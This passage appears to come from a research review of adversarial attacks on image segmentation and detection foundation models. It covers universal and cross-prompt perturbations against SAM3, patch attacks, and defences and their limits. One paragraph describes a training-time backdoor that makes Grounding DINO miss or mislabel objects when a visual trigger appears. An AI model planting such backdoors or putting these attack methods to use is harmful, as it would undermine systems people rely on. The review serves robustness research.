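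In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) computed one perturbation for all images and phrases. It lowers these scores, shrinks or displaces the predicted outlines and disturbs the image features. Averaged over five datasets, SAM3's AP for outlines was 59.4% on clean images, 56.7% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, 18.7% at 8/255 and 5.8% at 16/255. Ordinary segmentation models collapse at much smaller budgets, but the attacks on them compute a new perturbation for each image, so the results don't show that SAM3 is more robust.

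Attacking only the probability that the concept is present had little effect, leaving AP at 57.3%. Attacking only the candidates' own probabilities lowered AP to 37.5%. The full perturbation also transferred to SAM3.1, a later version, and lowered its AP from 45.8% to 13.7%. In video, perturbing the first 14 frames lowered AP on the clean fifteenth frame by 10.4 points, because SAM3 carries information from one frame to the next.

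In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a perturbation to work whether the user gives SAM3 a phrase, a point or a box. They trained the perturbation on the prompts that were hardest to attack, with a budget of 10/255. The table shows mIoU on still images before and after the attack.

| Prompt and dataset | SAM3 | SAM3.1 | EfficientSAM3 |
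|---|---|---|---|
| Text, SA-CO | 87.5 → 0.1 | 72.7 → 0.6 | 75.1 → 11.2 |
| Point, DAVIS | 68.2 → 0.3 | 42.0 → 0.6 | 45.0 → 33.8 |
| Box, DAVIS | 88.0 → 4.0 | 88.5 → 14.9 | 66.0 → 52.9 |

Boxes were harder to attack than points, perhaps because a box already gives the model the object's location. Text prompts look the most vulnerable, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they were tested on SA-CO, the dataset used to train the perturbation, and the other prompts were tested on a different dataset.

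The two SAM3 studies report very different results for an older attack, introduced for SAM2 in *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025). In Wang and colleagues' tests, an adapted version lowered SAM3's average AP by less than 3 points. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it lowered average mIoU from 81.7% to 11.6%. Zhou and colleagues allowed a larger budget and trained the perturbation on 1,500 images for 15 epochs. Wang and colleagues used 100 images for one epoch, which may have been too little training.

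There are fewer results for newer detectors. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), RF-DETR, a detector built on a foundation model, had an AP of 72.7% for people under AdvPatch without a defence and 89.2% with the paper's defence. The undefended score is about twice Faster R-CNN's under AdvPatch in the PBCAT tests, though the set-ups may differ.

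Text-prompted detectors can also have a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) considers a user who pays someone else to adapt Grounding DINO to a private dataset. The person hired can train the detector to miss or mislabel objects whenever a chosen visual trigger appears. Unlike an adversarial example, this attack changes the model during training.

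Defending foundation models is difficult partly because retraining them takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues tried retraining only SAM3's last layers on attacked images. AP on clean images stayed at about 60%, but the original perturbation reduced it to 20.8%. A new perturbation computed against the retrained model reduced it only to 32.3%. An attack tailored to the retrained model should do at least as much damage as the original, so the new perturbation was not a strong test. *Dithering Defense* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. Its image encoder stays frozen, so adversarial training would mean retraining the whole model.
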